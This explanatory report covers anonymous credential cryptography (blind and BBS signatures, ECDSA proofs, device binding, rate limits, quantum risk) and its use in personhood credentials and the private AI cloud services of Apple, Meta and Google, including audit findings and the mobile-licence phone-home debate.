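David Chaum's blind signature, from the early 1980s, lets an issuer sign a message without learning what the message says. In the usual version, which uses RSA, the issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The signature on a message *m* is *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals *m*.

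Suppose that *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and that the holder wants a signature on the message 4:

1. The holder picks a secret blinding factor, 2, and computes 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer receives only the 32.
2. The issuer confirms that the holder is entitled to a credential and signs: 32⁷ mod 33 = 32. (The result equals the input only by a coincidence of these small numbers.)
3. The holder divides by the blinding factor. Modulo 33, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves 1. The holder gets 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves 16.
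4. The verifier receives the message 4 and the signature 16. It computes 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, so the signature is valid.

The issuer has seen 32, and the verifier has seen 4 and 16. They cannot link these numbers by pooling their records. A holder with the message 5 and the blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32, because 5 × 7³ = 1,715, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33. Every message that shares no factor with 33 has some blinding factor that produces 32, so the issuer could not work out which message it had signed even with unlimited computing power.

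In practice, *n* has more than 600 digits, and the signed message is a hash of a long random serial number. Without the hash, anyone could choose 16, cube it and present 16 as a signature on 4.

Blind signatures have two limits. Because the issuer cannot see the message, the signature can express only one fact, such as "over 18", and the issuer needs a separate key for each fact. The holder can also use each signature only once without being recognised, because a second showing would repeat the same two numbers, 4 and 16. Stefan Brands later designed credentials that carry attributes, which became Microsoft's U-Prove. Paquin (2023) explains that a U-Prove holder still needs a new credential for each unlinkable use.

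### Proving that a signature exists

In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya described a credential that its holder could use any number of times. For each use, the holder makes a new zero-knowledge proof of having the issuer's signature, without showing the signature itself.

Such proofs often build on a short exchange that Claus Schnorr devised. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and therefore multiply by whole numbers. Given a point *G* and a multiple *Z* = *zG*, an ordinary computer has no practical way to find *z*. A holder can prove knowledge of *z* like this:

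1. The holder picks a random number *k* and sends *R* = *kG*.
2. The verifier replies with a random number *c*.
3. The holder sends *s* = *k* + *cz*.
4. The verifier checks that *sG* = *R* + *cZ*.

Someone who does not know *z* can prepare an answer for one value of *c* but not for the rest. The random *k* masks *z* in the reply, so the verifier learns nothing else about *z*. In practice the holder usually computes *c* as a hash of *R* and the verifier's nonce, so the proof takes a single message and an old proof fails against a new nonce.

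A holder can prove knowledge of a signature in this way only if the equation that makes the signature valid is simple. According to *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2024), Camenisch and Lysyanskaya identified this as the central design problem. Their 2001 system solved it with a variant of RSA, but a basic showing of a credential took several hundred exponentiations. IBM built its Idemix system on their signatures, which Paquin describes as ten times slower and larger than Brands' scheme.

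### How BBS works

BBS signatures, which take their name from Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, do the same job with much less computation. The issuer has a secret number *x*. Everyone knows a set of fixed points *G*, *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, one *H* for each attribute. To sign the attributes *a*₁ to *a*ₗ, which could be "over 18", a birth date and a postcode written as numbers, the issuer picks a random number *e* and computes:

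*C* = *G* + *a*₁*H*₁ + *a*₂*H*₂ + … + *a*ₗ*H*ₗ

*A* = *C* / (*x* + *e*)

The signature is the pair (*A*, *e*). On the curve that most implementations use, it is 80 bytes long however many attributes there are. Changing an attribute changes *C*, and only someone who knows *x* can divide the new *C* by *x* + *e*. The issuer publishes *x* times a point on a companion curve, and a function called a pairing can compare multiples across the two curves. This lets a verifier who has *A*, *e* and the attributes check that (*x* + *e*)*A* = *C* without knowing *x*.

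Sending *A* and *e* would identify the holder, so the holder disguises them before each showing. In Tessaro (2026), in *A Tale of BBS Credentials*, the disguise uses a new random number *r*. With the equation written as above, the holder computes:

*A*′ = *rA*

*B*′ = *r*(*C* − *eA*)

Since (*x* + *e*)*A* = *C*, the part in brackets is *xA*, and *B*′ is therefore *x* times *A*′. The verifier confirms this with the pairing. The holder must also show that the two points came from signed attributes. To disclose only *a*₁, the holder rearranges the equations into:

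*G* + *a*₁*H*₁ = (1/*r*)*B*′ + (*e*/*r*)*A*′ − *a*₂*H*₂ − … − *a*ₗ*H*ₗ

The verifier can compute the left side. On the right, the verifier knows the points but not the numbers that multiply them, which include the undisclosed attributes. The holder proves that they know those numbers, using a larger version of Schnorr's exchange. This convinces the verifier that the issuer signed "over 18" together with some other attributes, but reveals nothing about those other attributes.

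*A*′ is a completely random point, and *B*′ depends only on *A*′ and the issuer's key. Any credential from that issuer could have produced the same pair with a suitable *r*, just as any message could have led to 32 in the blind signature.

Tessaro and Zhu's *Revisiting BBS Signatures* gives a proof of two points and *k* + 3 numbers, where *k* is the number of hidden attributes. With ten attributes, one of them disclosed, the proof takes 2 × 48 + 12 × 32 = 480 bytes. Tessaro and Zhu later noted that this short proof relies on a less standard assumption when the holder discloses only some attributes. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025), the draft internet standard, uses another proof from Tessaro and Zhu's paper.

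The two 2004 papers that introduced BBS did not prove it secure, so implementers adopted BBS+, a longer version that had a proof. In 2023 Tessaro and Zhu proved the original secure under the same assumption, and the draft standard switched to it. In mid-2026 the IRTF, the research arm of the internet standards community, still listed the specification as a draft.

With basic BBS, the holder can only reveal an attribute or withhold it. To prove that a birth date is early enough, or that a country is on a list, the holder needs an additional zero-knowledge proof. An issuer can make some of these proofs unnecessary by including attributes such as "over 18".

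### A test for unlinkability

Cryptographers define unlinkability through a game. The attacker controls the issuer and every verifier, and gives credentials to two honest holders, Anna and Ben. It can ask either of them to show their credential as often as it likes. Then a referee secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, and that person shows their credential once more. The attacker has to say who it was. The scheme is unlinkable if no feasible strategy does noticeably better than guessing.

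For the game to be fair, Anna and Ben must disclose the same attributes in the final round, or the attacker could use the differences to tell them apart. The issuer must also have signed both credentials under the same public key. An issuer that secretly used a different key for each person could recognise everyone, so holders need a way to confirm that they all see the same key.

Under these conditions, BBS and Camenisch–Lysyanskaya credentials are unlinkable even when the issuer and the verifiers collude. Blind signatures are also unlinkable if Anna and Ben use each one only once. The game covers only the cryptographic messages, so a network address sent alongside them could still identify Anna.

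The issuer's public key can also reveal the holder's affiliation or location when the issuer is, for example, a university or a local government, as Xie, Song and Cai (2025) point out in *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks*. If a town council issues proofs of age, every showing reveals the town. With an issuer-hiding credential, the holder proves only that the issuer belongs to an approved set. Showing a credential in Xie and colleagues' scheme takes about a second.

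### Working with the signatures that already exist

Most governments that issue digital identity documents sign them with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature, rather than BBS. Frigo and shelat found in informal interviews that issuers seemed unwilling or unable to replace their signing hardware, much of which supports only RSA or ECDSA. Two practical methods give ECDSA credentials some privacy.

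The issuer can give each person a batch of copies of a credential, to use once each. In each copy, the issuer signs a list of hashes, each computed from one attribute and a random number. To disclose an attribute, the holder reveals it with its random number, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the list. Every copy has different random numbers, a different device key and a different signature, so two verifiers can't use these values to match their records.

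However, because the issuer made all the copies, it can keep a record of who received each signature. A verifier can then learn a holder's name by sending the issuer a single signature. Batches therefore fail the unlinkability game, in which the issuer and the verifiers collude. They are also cumbersome, because showing a credential 1,000 times requires 1,000 signed copies.

The European Union's digital identity wallet is starting with batches of credentials. Member states must offer the wallet to citizens by the end of 2026 (Bormann and Lehmann, *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets*, 2026). The cryptographer Anja Lehmann argues that batches do not meet the unlinkability requirement in the EU's regulation. Her criticism is fair if the issuer counts as a possible adversary, as it should for a state-issued identity document.

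**Proofs about ECDSA signatures.** Longfellow, the Google system that Frigo and shelat describe, keeps the issuer's ordinary signature but never shows it. For a mobile driving licence, the phone proves four statements at once:

- the issuer signed a certain document;
- the document contains the hash of the disclosed attribute, such as "over 18";
- the document is valid today;
- the document names a device key, and that key has just signed the verifier's request.

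The document, the device key and both signatures stay on the phone. To make the proof, the phone turns the four checks into a long series of additions and multiplications. It then encodes the secret values in a large table, so that a false value would affect many entries, and commits to the table with hashes. The proof opens 128 randomly chosen columns, which do not reveal the secrets because the table also contains random padding. Because the columns are chosen at random, a cheater will almost certainly be caught, as in the card version of sudoku.

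On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, the proof took 1.17 seconds to make and 0.68 seconds to check. Most of the computation was hashing the document, which could be up to 2,231 bytes long. Proving knowledge of an ECDSA signature alone took about 59 milliseconds on a server, while a comparable BBS+ proof took 10 milliseconds. Earlier systems were far slower, and one from 2016 took 61 to 160 seconds for a full showing.

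The proofs are about 300 KB, according to eid-privacy's reference page *Longfellow*. That is roughly 600 times the size of the BBS example. Microsoft's Crescent, which also works with existing credentials, does much of its computation in advance. eid-privacy (2025) reports that preparing a mobile driving licence for Crescent took 140 seconds and 1.1 GB on a workstation, and that this step is needed only once per credential.

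Longfellow's one-second delay and 300 KB proof are acceptable for occasional online age checks, and issuers don't have to change anything. This makes it the quickest way to get real unlinkability for documents people already have. It is less suitable for tapping a phone on a ticket gate, where the connection is slow and people expect an instant response.

### Tying a credential to a phone

A credential is only data, so its holder could copy it for a thousand strangers. If it were an ordinary certificate, the verifier would eventually notice the same key being used again and again. But valid proofs from an anonymous credential can't be linked to each other, so the verifier couldn't tell that they came from copies. Frigo and shelat consider this potential for large-scale abuse the most critical obstacle to deployment.

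The usual answer is device binding. A phone's secure chip generates a key pair and never releases the secret key. The issuer includes the public key in the credential. Each time the holder shows the credential, the chip must sign a new nonce from the verifier, so a copy of the credential is useless without the chip.

An ordinary signature from the chip would identify the phone, so the holder has to prove in zero knowledge that the signature exists. Longfellow proves this as one of its four statements. This proof is harder with BBS because the secure chips in today's phones can sign only with standard schemes such as ECDSA, and BBS uses an incompatible curve. Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026) say in *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* that this mismatch was a key reason the EU wallet is starting without anonymous credentials.

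Their solution is to use BBS for the attributes and ECDSA only for the phone. They rewrite the check of the chip's signature as:

*zK* = *αG* + *Q*

*Q* is the phone's public key, which has to stay secret because it is the same every time. The chip generates the point *K* at random for each signature, so the holder can reveal it safely. The verifier works out *α* from *K* and the nonce. The holder then only has to prove that they know a number *z* that makes the equation true for the *Q* inside the BBS credential. Since the nonce is public, the proof does not need to cover any hashing, which was the slowest part of Longfellow.

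Lehmann and Zacharakis tested three versions. The one with the smallest proof produced 1.46 KB in 344 milliseconds. The most conservative version, which avoids general-purpose proof systems, took about as long but produced a 172 KB proof. The table compares the main options. Its times come from different machines and are only a rough guide.

| Method | Size of proof | Time to make it | Unlinkable if issuer and verifiers collude? |
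|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of ECDSA credentials | No proof; the holder sends a signed copy | Very short | No |
| Longfellow, with device binding | About 300 KB | 1.17 s in 2024; about 0.5 s in Lehmann and Zacharakis's newer figure | Yes |
| BBS, without device binding | About 0.5 KB | About 10 ms (BBS+ on a server) | Yes |
| BBS, with ECDSA device binding | About 2 KB | About 0.35 s | Yes |

BBS with device binding looks like the better long-term design. It is small enough for a tap, and engineers can add features without redesigning one very large proof. Lehmann and Zacharakis report that errors in such large proofs have repeatedly caused serious vulnerabilities, and that more than eight years of efforts to standardise general proof systems have not led to agreement. But issuers would have to adopt BBS first. A draft credential format by Bormann (2026) already allows for an ECDSA device key.

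Device binding makes sharing harder but doesn't prevent it. Slamanig points out that the holder can still lend the phone to a friend. A holder could also leave a phone connected and sell its answers to strangers over the internet. Slamanig describes one proposed remedy, a separate hardware token that displays the holder's photograph, but this helps only when someone is there to look at it. In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed discouraging sharing by designing the credential so that anyone who shared it would also give away a valuable secret.

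### Limiting use without tracking

A service can reduce the damage from credential sharing by limiting how often people may use each credential. An ordinary website counts visits per account, which requires recognising the visitor. An anonymous credential can enforce the same limit with tags that match only when someone exceeds it.

Tessaro shows how a BBS holder can derive a pseudonym from a secret number *k* in the credential. A rate limit can use the same formula. Suppose that a service allows five uses a day. For each use, the holder picks a number *i* from 1 to 5 that they have not yet used that day, and sends the tag:

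*T* = *k* × *H*(service, date, *i*)

Here *H* is a hash function that outputs a point on the curve. The holder also proves that *k* is the secret number in a valid credential. The five tags look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know *k*. A sixth use has to repeat one of the five numbers, so it produces a tag the service has already seen, and the service refuses it. All the tags change the next day because the date changes.

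The service learns *i*, but this reveals little if the holder picks the numbers in random order. The holder could hide *i* altogether with a further proof that it lies between 1 and 5. The issuer must not know *k*, or it could compute everyone's tags in advance. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) specifies how an issuer can sign a credential that contains a number hidden from it.

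The IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026) is a draft standard for anonymous credentials with a built-in rate limit. Only someone with the issuer's secret key can check them, so they suit a company that issues credentials for its own service.

A rate limit applies to each credential, so someone with ten credentials gets ten times the allowance. The issuer has to ensure that each person gets only one, which is the aim of personhood credentials. Rate limits could also help with the chip checks described earlier. If each licensed chip had one credential and could produce only one tag per round, a single chip in the right country could no longer respond on behalf of 10,000 others.

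### Quantum computers and old records

A large enough quantum computer could factor an RSA modulus and recover the secret number *x* from a BBS issuer's public key. An attacker could then forge RSA blind signatures, Camenisch–Lysyanskaya credentials and BBS credentials. ECDSA would fail in the same way, so batches offer no protection. eid-privacy classes Longfellow's proof system as safe against quantum attack, but an attacker could forge the issuer's ECDSA signature and then make a valid proof about the forgery.

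Forgery becomes a problem only once a sufficiently powerful quantum computer exists, and issuers can change schemes before then. Anonymity needs protection now, because a verifier can store today's showings and analyse them decades later. Looker and colleagues state that the privacy of BBS proofs holds even against a quantum computer. An attacker who learned *x* could confirm that *B*′ is *x* times *A*′, as the verifier already did, but every credential from that issuer would still fit the pair equally well. Past uses of an RSA blind signature stay anonymous for the same reason.

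Pseudonyms and rate-limit tags do not have this protection. A quantum computer could work out *k* from a single tag, then compute the holder's tags for every other date and link them all. For lasting anonymity, a service should delete old tags as soon as the period they cover ends.

The main candidates to replace today's signatures use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding a short path between points in such a grid seems hard even for quantum computers. Many designs use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys and proofs smaller. These patterns can also help an attacker, and researchers have found quantum algorithms that exploit them in some structured-lattice problems. No known attack breaks ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US structured-lattice standards for key exchange and signatures.

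Designers will have to check each lattice-based credential scheme separately rather than rely on the strength of those two standards, because these schemes combine signatures with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, often on structured lattices and with their own settings. In many lattice schemes, the commitments hide their contents only as long as the lattice problem stays hard, so a later breakthrough could expose past showings of a credential. Replacing BBS with such a scheme could therefore make credentials harder to forge but make their holders' anonymity less durable.

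Another option is to avoid lattices and combine a proof system like Longfellow's with a signature that relies only on hash functions. This is slow, because checking a hash-based signature can take hundreds or thousands of hash computations. The phone in Frigo and shelat's tests needed about half a second to prove 32 steps of a single hash computation.

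## Where are anonymous credentials used or proposed in AI?

Apple, Meta and Google use anonymous tokens to let people use some of their AI services without learning who they are. Researchers have also proposed anonymous credentials to show that an online account belongs to a person, not an AI system.

### Personhood credentials

Websites have few good ways left to keep out automated accounts. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a program that passes the widely used reCAPTCHAv2 puzzles with no more attempts than a person needs. Phone numbers and email addresses are easy to get in bulk. A selfie with a passport reveals much more than whether the user is human, and AI can now fake one.

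Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed an anonymous credential for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential under two rules:

- Each issuer gives each person at most one credential.
- The holder has a separate pseudonym at each service. Nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their data.

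The proposal assumes that an AI system can neither turn up in person nor forge the issuer's signature. The second assumption depends on the security of the signature scheme, which issuers would have to replace if someone broke it.

The pseudonym could work like the rate-limit tags described earlier, without the date and the counter:

*P* = *k* × *H*(service)

*k* is again a secret number in the credential. A forum would see the same *P* whenever Anna signed up, so it could refuse her a second account and, if it banned her, keep her from returning under a new name. A dating site would see an unrelated number for her.

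Suppose someone wants to run 10,000 AI-written accounts on that forum. AI can write the posts at little cost, but the operator would still need credentials from 10,000 people. But the credential does not show who wrote a post, so Anna could let an AI system write everything under her one account. Requiring credentials would therefore reduce the number of fake people on the forum, but not necessarily the amount of AI-generated text.

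Such a credential would also suit the authenticated connections between users and models that Petrie and colleagues considered, because the developer would learn that a person was connected but would see only a pseudonym.

### Objections and replies

People without a recognised identity document or a suitable phone could lose access to services that require a credential. Adler and colleagues propose reducing this risk by having several issuers that accept different evidence, such as government documents, biometrics or a person's social connections. But each issuer applies the limit of one credential per person separately, so one person may be able to open five accounts on a forum that accepts five issuers. This is probably acceptable, since an operator who wanted 10,000 accounts would still need at least 2,000 people.

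Issuers would also have a lot of power. Unlinkability prevents an issuer from tracking people across the web, but the issuer could still refuse someone a credential, cancel it, or give credentials to people who do not exist. If there are several issuers, someone refused by one can try another. In Porcelli's design, a state can revoke a person's digital identity, but the tokens the person already holds keep working until the issuer's current key expires. If an issuer cheats, websites can stop accepting its key, but its honest users then lose their tokens too.

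Holders may sell or rent out their credentials. Porcelli notes that users of Idena, a system that verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, rented their keys to "puppeteers". Adler and colleagues propose making credentials expire or having holders confirm their identity regularly. This would limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but a willing seller can renew it. Limiting each person to one identity per service is a stronger protection, because sellers have only one to sell and give up their own place on the service. Even so, where many people need money, 10,000 identities may not cost very much.

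The hardest objection to answer is that if a check is easy and private, websites that now ask for nothing may start to require it. Adler and colleagues fear a worse outcome without such credentials, in which institutions respond to AI-run accounts by demanding full identification. Some evidence supports their view. According to research cited by Porcelli, in US states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the websites that carry them out, and it often asks for face photos and government documents. A personhood credential would be much better than that, but it would be worse than no check for someone who cannot get one or does not want to depend on an issuer's approval to read the news. Rules about when a website may ask for a credential would therefore matter as much as the cryptography.

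### Newer personhood systems

By late 2026, according to Porcelli, nobody had deployed personhood credentials as Adler and colleagues defined them. Several related systems exist or are in development:

| System | Evidence that someone is a person | What a website receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | An iris scan | A zero-knowledge proof and a pseudonym for that service | Relies on a biometric and on one private operator |
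| PACT, built into the browser | An account, subscription or phone number | A proof with a tag that stays the same for a set period | Attackers can get the same accounts and numbers |
| Clear Human Web | A state-issued digital identity | A blind-signed token | Needs the EU's identity wallets and a registered issuer |

World is the largest of these and says it has verified about 18 million people. PACT's tag does not depend on the website, so two websites could tell that they had the same visitor during the same period. PACT therefore does not meet Adler and colleagues' requirement of a separate pseudonym for each website.

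In the Clear Human Web, Porcelli's own proposal, a person's wallet would show their state-issued identity to a single issuer once per period, without disclosing a name or any other attribute the wallet can withhold. The issuer would blind-sign a fixed number of tokens, and the browser would spend one for each session on a participating website. The website would learn only that a trusted issuer had signed the token.

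This is more private than a lasting pseudonym, but the website could not recognise someone it had banned. Users could also get around the limit on tokens, because the issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, and the current wallet design lets users delete that pseudonym and get another. If the state ran the issuer, it would know which citizens had collected tokens, though not which websites they visited. Porcelli's long-term version would replace the tokens with a zero-knowledge proof and give each person one pseudonym per website, which is close to the 2024 proposal.

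### One request to Apple's cloud

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks that are too demanding for the model on a phone or computer. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that even summarising an email uses it, and that users cannot choose to keep all processing on the device.

The server has to read the email to summarise it. Apple therefore tries to ensure that the server does not know whose email it is and cannot keep a copy. Suppose that Anna asks her iPhone for a summary. Based on Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* and Dittmar and colleagues' analysis, the request goes like this:

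1. **Token.** The phone shows Apple's identity service that it may use the system. The service blind-signs a long-lived token, which Apple cannot later match to Anna. The phone uses this token to get a batch of one-time tokens, also blind-signed, from a separate Apple service.
2. **Attestation.** Apple's load balancer suggests a small group of servers. The phone checks their certificates and compares the signed measurements of their software with a public log. It encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
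3. **Relay.** The phone sends the encrypted request and a one-time token to a relay run by another company. The relay passes them on to Apple without the phone's IP address.
4. **Processing.** Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside it and summarises the email.
5. **Deletion.** The server sends back the encrypted summary and deletes the request. Each time it restarts, it also replaces the encryption keys for its data storage, so nobody can read anything left there by mistake.

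The phone also uses the relay when it collects its one-time tokens, but not when it contacts the identity service. Each party therefore learns something different:

| Party | What it learns about the request | What it learns about location |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's identity service | That Anna's device may use the system, but not what she asks | Her IP address, which usually gives a rough area |
| Relay company | When the phone sends something and how much | Her IP address |
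| Apple's gateway | That someone with a valid token made a request | Only the relay's address |
| Server | The email, the summary and the long-lived token | Any places mentioned in the email |
| Anna's phone | What software the server runs | Nothing reliable about where the server is |

The separation fails if Apple and the relay company share their records. They could then match a request to an IP address by its time and size, without breaking any encryption. Anna's name may also appear in the email itself, and no token or relay can hide that from the server.

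The last row matters more since Apple announced, in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, that it would run the service on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud as well as on its own machines. InfoQ (2026) notes that the regions are undisclosed. Anna's phone can verify the software that reads her email, but she cannot find out which country it runs in.

### How Meta's and Google's services differ

Meta's Private Processing does similar work for WhatsApp, such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the same sequence of anonymous token, relay, attestation and deletion. The internet company Fastly runs the relay. The servers combine AMD processors with Nvidia H100s, both in confidential-computing mode.

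With some features, however, the relay hides the user's IP address only while Meta's system chooses a server. The encrypted request can then go directly to that server, and Meta acknowledges that it may see the address. Meta still cannot read the messages, but it can learn roughly where the user is and when they use the feature. Because Meta also runs WhatsApp, it could probably match the address to an account.

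Meta also acknowledges that the H100's main memory and the fast links between H100s are unencrypted. Meta relies partly on how hard they would be to tap.

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips. According to The Hacker News (2025), other companies operate its relays, and anonymous tokens separate checking who may use the service from processing requests. For the first release, Google relied on an outside auditor to confirm that the design met strict privacy guidelines, and it planned to add more ways for others to verify the system. Apple publishes its server software for anyone to inspect, so its users had to take less on trust than Google's users, who relied on the company and its auditor.

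### What outside tests found

Outside researchers and auditors found weaknesses in the anonymity of all three services.

Dittmar and colleagues examined Apple's software and altered the tokens on their own devices. Each one-time token contains a hash of the long-lived token and a random number called a salt. Anyone with both tokens and the salt can link the two tokens. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the server that handles the request. But the long-lived token lasts for several days, so a compromised server that kept records could recognise a returning device, though not whose it was. Apple spreads requests across many servers, so one server would see only a small part of anyone's activity.

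The researchers also found that a "one-time" token worked two to five times. Apple's servers accepted a long-lived token even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros, as long as a valid one-time token came with it. Apple clarified its documentation in response but did not change the checks.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, found a more practical attack. Once the victim approved a password prompt, a malicious program on their Mac could copy the tokens and send them to another Mac. The thief could then use up the victim's daily allowance of Apple's AI, but could not read the victim's requests. The victim would see only a message that the service was unavailable, and could not cancel the tokens. Apple could not trace the thief because the system hides IP addresses and device identities.

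Apple has since moved the tokens to better-protected storage, which Zhou and colleagues consider a partial fix. A full fix would need the kind of device binding described earlier, which does not identify the device. Personhood credentials need this protection even more, because a thief could take the victim's only identity at a service.

Meta commissioned two audits before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Four are especially relevant to anonymity and location:

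- **Changing keys could identify users (medium severity).** This is the risk, mentioned earlier, of an issuer that uses a different key for each person. Phones now get the keys through Fastly, which makes it harder for Meta to single anyone out.
- **The attestation might not be fresh (high).** A server could have presented old evidence. Meta's current design includes a nonce from the phone.
- **The attestation did not tie the server to Meta (high).** A genuine AMD machine somewhere else might have passed. Meta's current design includes a public record of authorised machines.
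- **Attackers could target users by region (informational).** Meta chooses servers partly by region, so someone who controlled the servers in one region could presumably reach the people there.

CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before it released the feature. The security company NCC Group found another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Finding so many problems in a system designed for privacy is a good reason to have outside audits and to expect that some flaws remain.

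NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Google's service and found that timing differences in the relay might unmask users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise. That is reasonable for a busy service, but the protection would be weaker at quiet times, when fewer people could have sent a given request. NCC Group noted that it could only partly review some components, including the relay.

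### Which side has to identify itself

These services use attestation to identify the hardware to a user, who stays anonymous. A government chip check instead identifies the hardware to a regulator, and the chip's owner may want privacy.

| | Private AI service | Government chip check |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the attestation | The company's server | The owner's chip |
| Who checks it | The user's device | A regulator or its verifier |
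| Whose identity the design hides | The user's | Nobody's, if the chip uses an ordinary signature |

Apple and Meta keep records of the individual machines they use. Apple has a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service, and Meta lets eligible researchers see its list of authorised machines. The companies accept this because the lists help users trust them. A chip owner facing a government check may want to keep the same kind of list secret above all else.

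If a regulator copied Apple's design for chip checks, the tokens would hide a cloud company's customers but not its chips. To make the check private, the chip itself would have to hold the anonymous credential, as Anna's phone does.

The relay would also make a delay-based location check less precise. Suppose a chip is 50 km from a landmark server and the relay is 1,000 km from both. A direct reply could arrive in about 0.5 ms, which would place the chip within 50 km of the server. Through the relay, the challenge and the reply would each travel about 2,000 km, so the round trip would take at least 20 ms and would show only that the chip was within 2,000 km. A delay-based check therefore needs a direct connection, which reveals the network address that the relay would hide.

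Anonymous customers could also conflict with export rules. BIS requires the names of remote users for H200 exports to China, and a cloud company that admitted customers only by anonymous token could not supply them. The token's issuer could instead check each customer first and refuse those whose parent companies are in a listed country. BIS would then have to trust the issuer's checks, because it would not receive a list of customers.

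## What can still reveal a credential holder's location or activity?

The unlinkability game described earlier covers only the cryptographic messages. Issuers also have to cancel credentials when people lose their phones, phones have internet addresses, and verifiers ask for particular facts at particular times. Any of these can reveal a holder's location or activity, even when the credential itself does not.

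### Credentials that phone home

A credential "phones home" when checking it sends a message to the issuer. This can happen with mobile driving licences, which more than a dozen US states offer. Normally the phone passes the data straight to the verifier's reader, and neither needs an internet connection. But the international standard, ISO/IEC 18013-5, includes an optional method called server retrieval. According to the *Mobile Driver's License (mDL) Implementation Guidelines* (2026) from AAMVA, the association of licensing officials in the United States and Canada, the verifier sends the licensing authority a token that identifies the holder, and the authority returns the holder's data in real time. The authority can therefore record when Anna showed her licence and to whom.

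On 2 June 2025, more than 80 organisations and experts published "No Phone Home", a statement calling for digital identity systems that cannot phone home. Commsrisk's *Experts and NGOs Back ‘No Phone Home’ Campaign Against Digital ID* reprints its main argument, that if the ability exists, "even inactively, it will eventually be used". ACLU's *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm* (2025) warns that governments could follow people's browsing once websites start to ask for digital identity documents.

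Most states had promised never to switch on server retrieval. In StateScoop's *Privacy advocates are worried about mobile driver’s licenses*, Timothy Ruff, who coordinated the campaign, calls this "privacy by policy" and says that one state, which he does not name, had switched on server retrieval by mistake. If his account is right, it supports the statement well, because the mistake would have been impossible if the feature did not exist.

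The replies mostly accepted the aim and disputed the blame:

- AAMVA agreed that licences should not phone home, but told StateScoop that it could not endorse putting privacy above interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together.
- The Identity and Access Forum's *Statement from the Identity & Access Forum Steering Committee on mDL Privacy* (2025), from an industry group, complained that critics had misrepresented the standard.
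- In Biometric Update's *ISO’s mDL standard can’t guarantee issuer trustworthiness*, people involved in standards work objected that the real concern was whether issuers could be trusted.
- Tobias Looker, who also worked on the BBS draft, pointed out on a web-standards mailing list that rival formats can phone home too. An issuer can put a unique web address in each person's credential, and a verifier's software may fetch it during the check.

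The industry group's criticism is partly fair, because the ACLU's press release gives the impression that digital licences notify the government at every use, while the standard requires the offline method and makes server retrieval optional. The group's argument about trust is less convincing, because the campaigners want a design that doesn't require people to trust the issuer on this.

The campaign has since got much of what it wanted in North America. AAMVA's *Mobile Driver's License Implementation Guidelines, Version 1.5* banned server retrieval for any authority that wants to join the association's service for distributing issuers' public keys. The July 2026 version keeps the ban, although each authority decides how closely to follow the guidelines. Dock, which sells identity software, expects the next edition of the ISO standard to move server retrieval into a separate document.

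Utah went further and passed a law that bars the state's new digital identity from including any mechanism that lets the issuer track its use, according to Stanley's *Utah Passes Nation’s Strongest Digital Identity Bill* (2026). The State of Utah's *Utah State Endorsed Digital Identity Example Statutory Language* (2026) also gives people a right to be free from state tracking of their digital identity, except where tracking is "authorized by law".

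### Cancelling a credential without asking about it

A verifier still needs to know whether the issuer has revoked a credential. Asking the issuer about that one credential, known as "phoning home", reveals to the issuer that the credential is being used. Status lists, short-lived credentials and cryptographic accumulators let verifiers avoid asking.

For a **status list**, the issuer publishes a row of bits, one per credential, and changes a bit from 0 to 1 when it revokes that credential. The verifier downloads the whole row and looks up the bit itself. A list for a million credentials takes 125 KB before compression, so a shop could fetch it every night, and the issuer would learn only that the shop checks credentials. Blockchain Commons quotes Manu Sporny, a co-author of the web standard for credentials, who considers this nowhere near as bad as phoning home.

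That is true if the lists are long and verifiers fetch them on a schedule. But an issuer could put Anna's credential on a list by itself, and then any request for that list would reveal her. Stored copies reduce this risk. GovStack's *Architecture Considerations for the Wallet* recommends status mechanisms that create no central record of where people use their wallets. However, the European Commission's rules for its blockchain-based credential system require issuers to host individuals' status data themselves, so the issuer's server may receive the requests.

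Status lists also make it harder to keep showings unlinkable. The verifier has to know which bit to read, and a fixed position identifies a credential just as a serial number would. If the issuer hands out batches of single-use copies, each copy needs its own position. For a million people with 30 copies each, the list needs 30 million bits, or 3.75 MB, and the issuer still knows which person each position belongs to.

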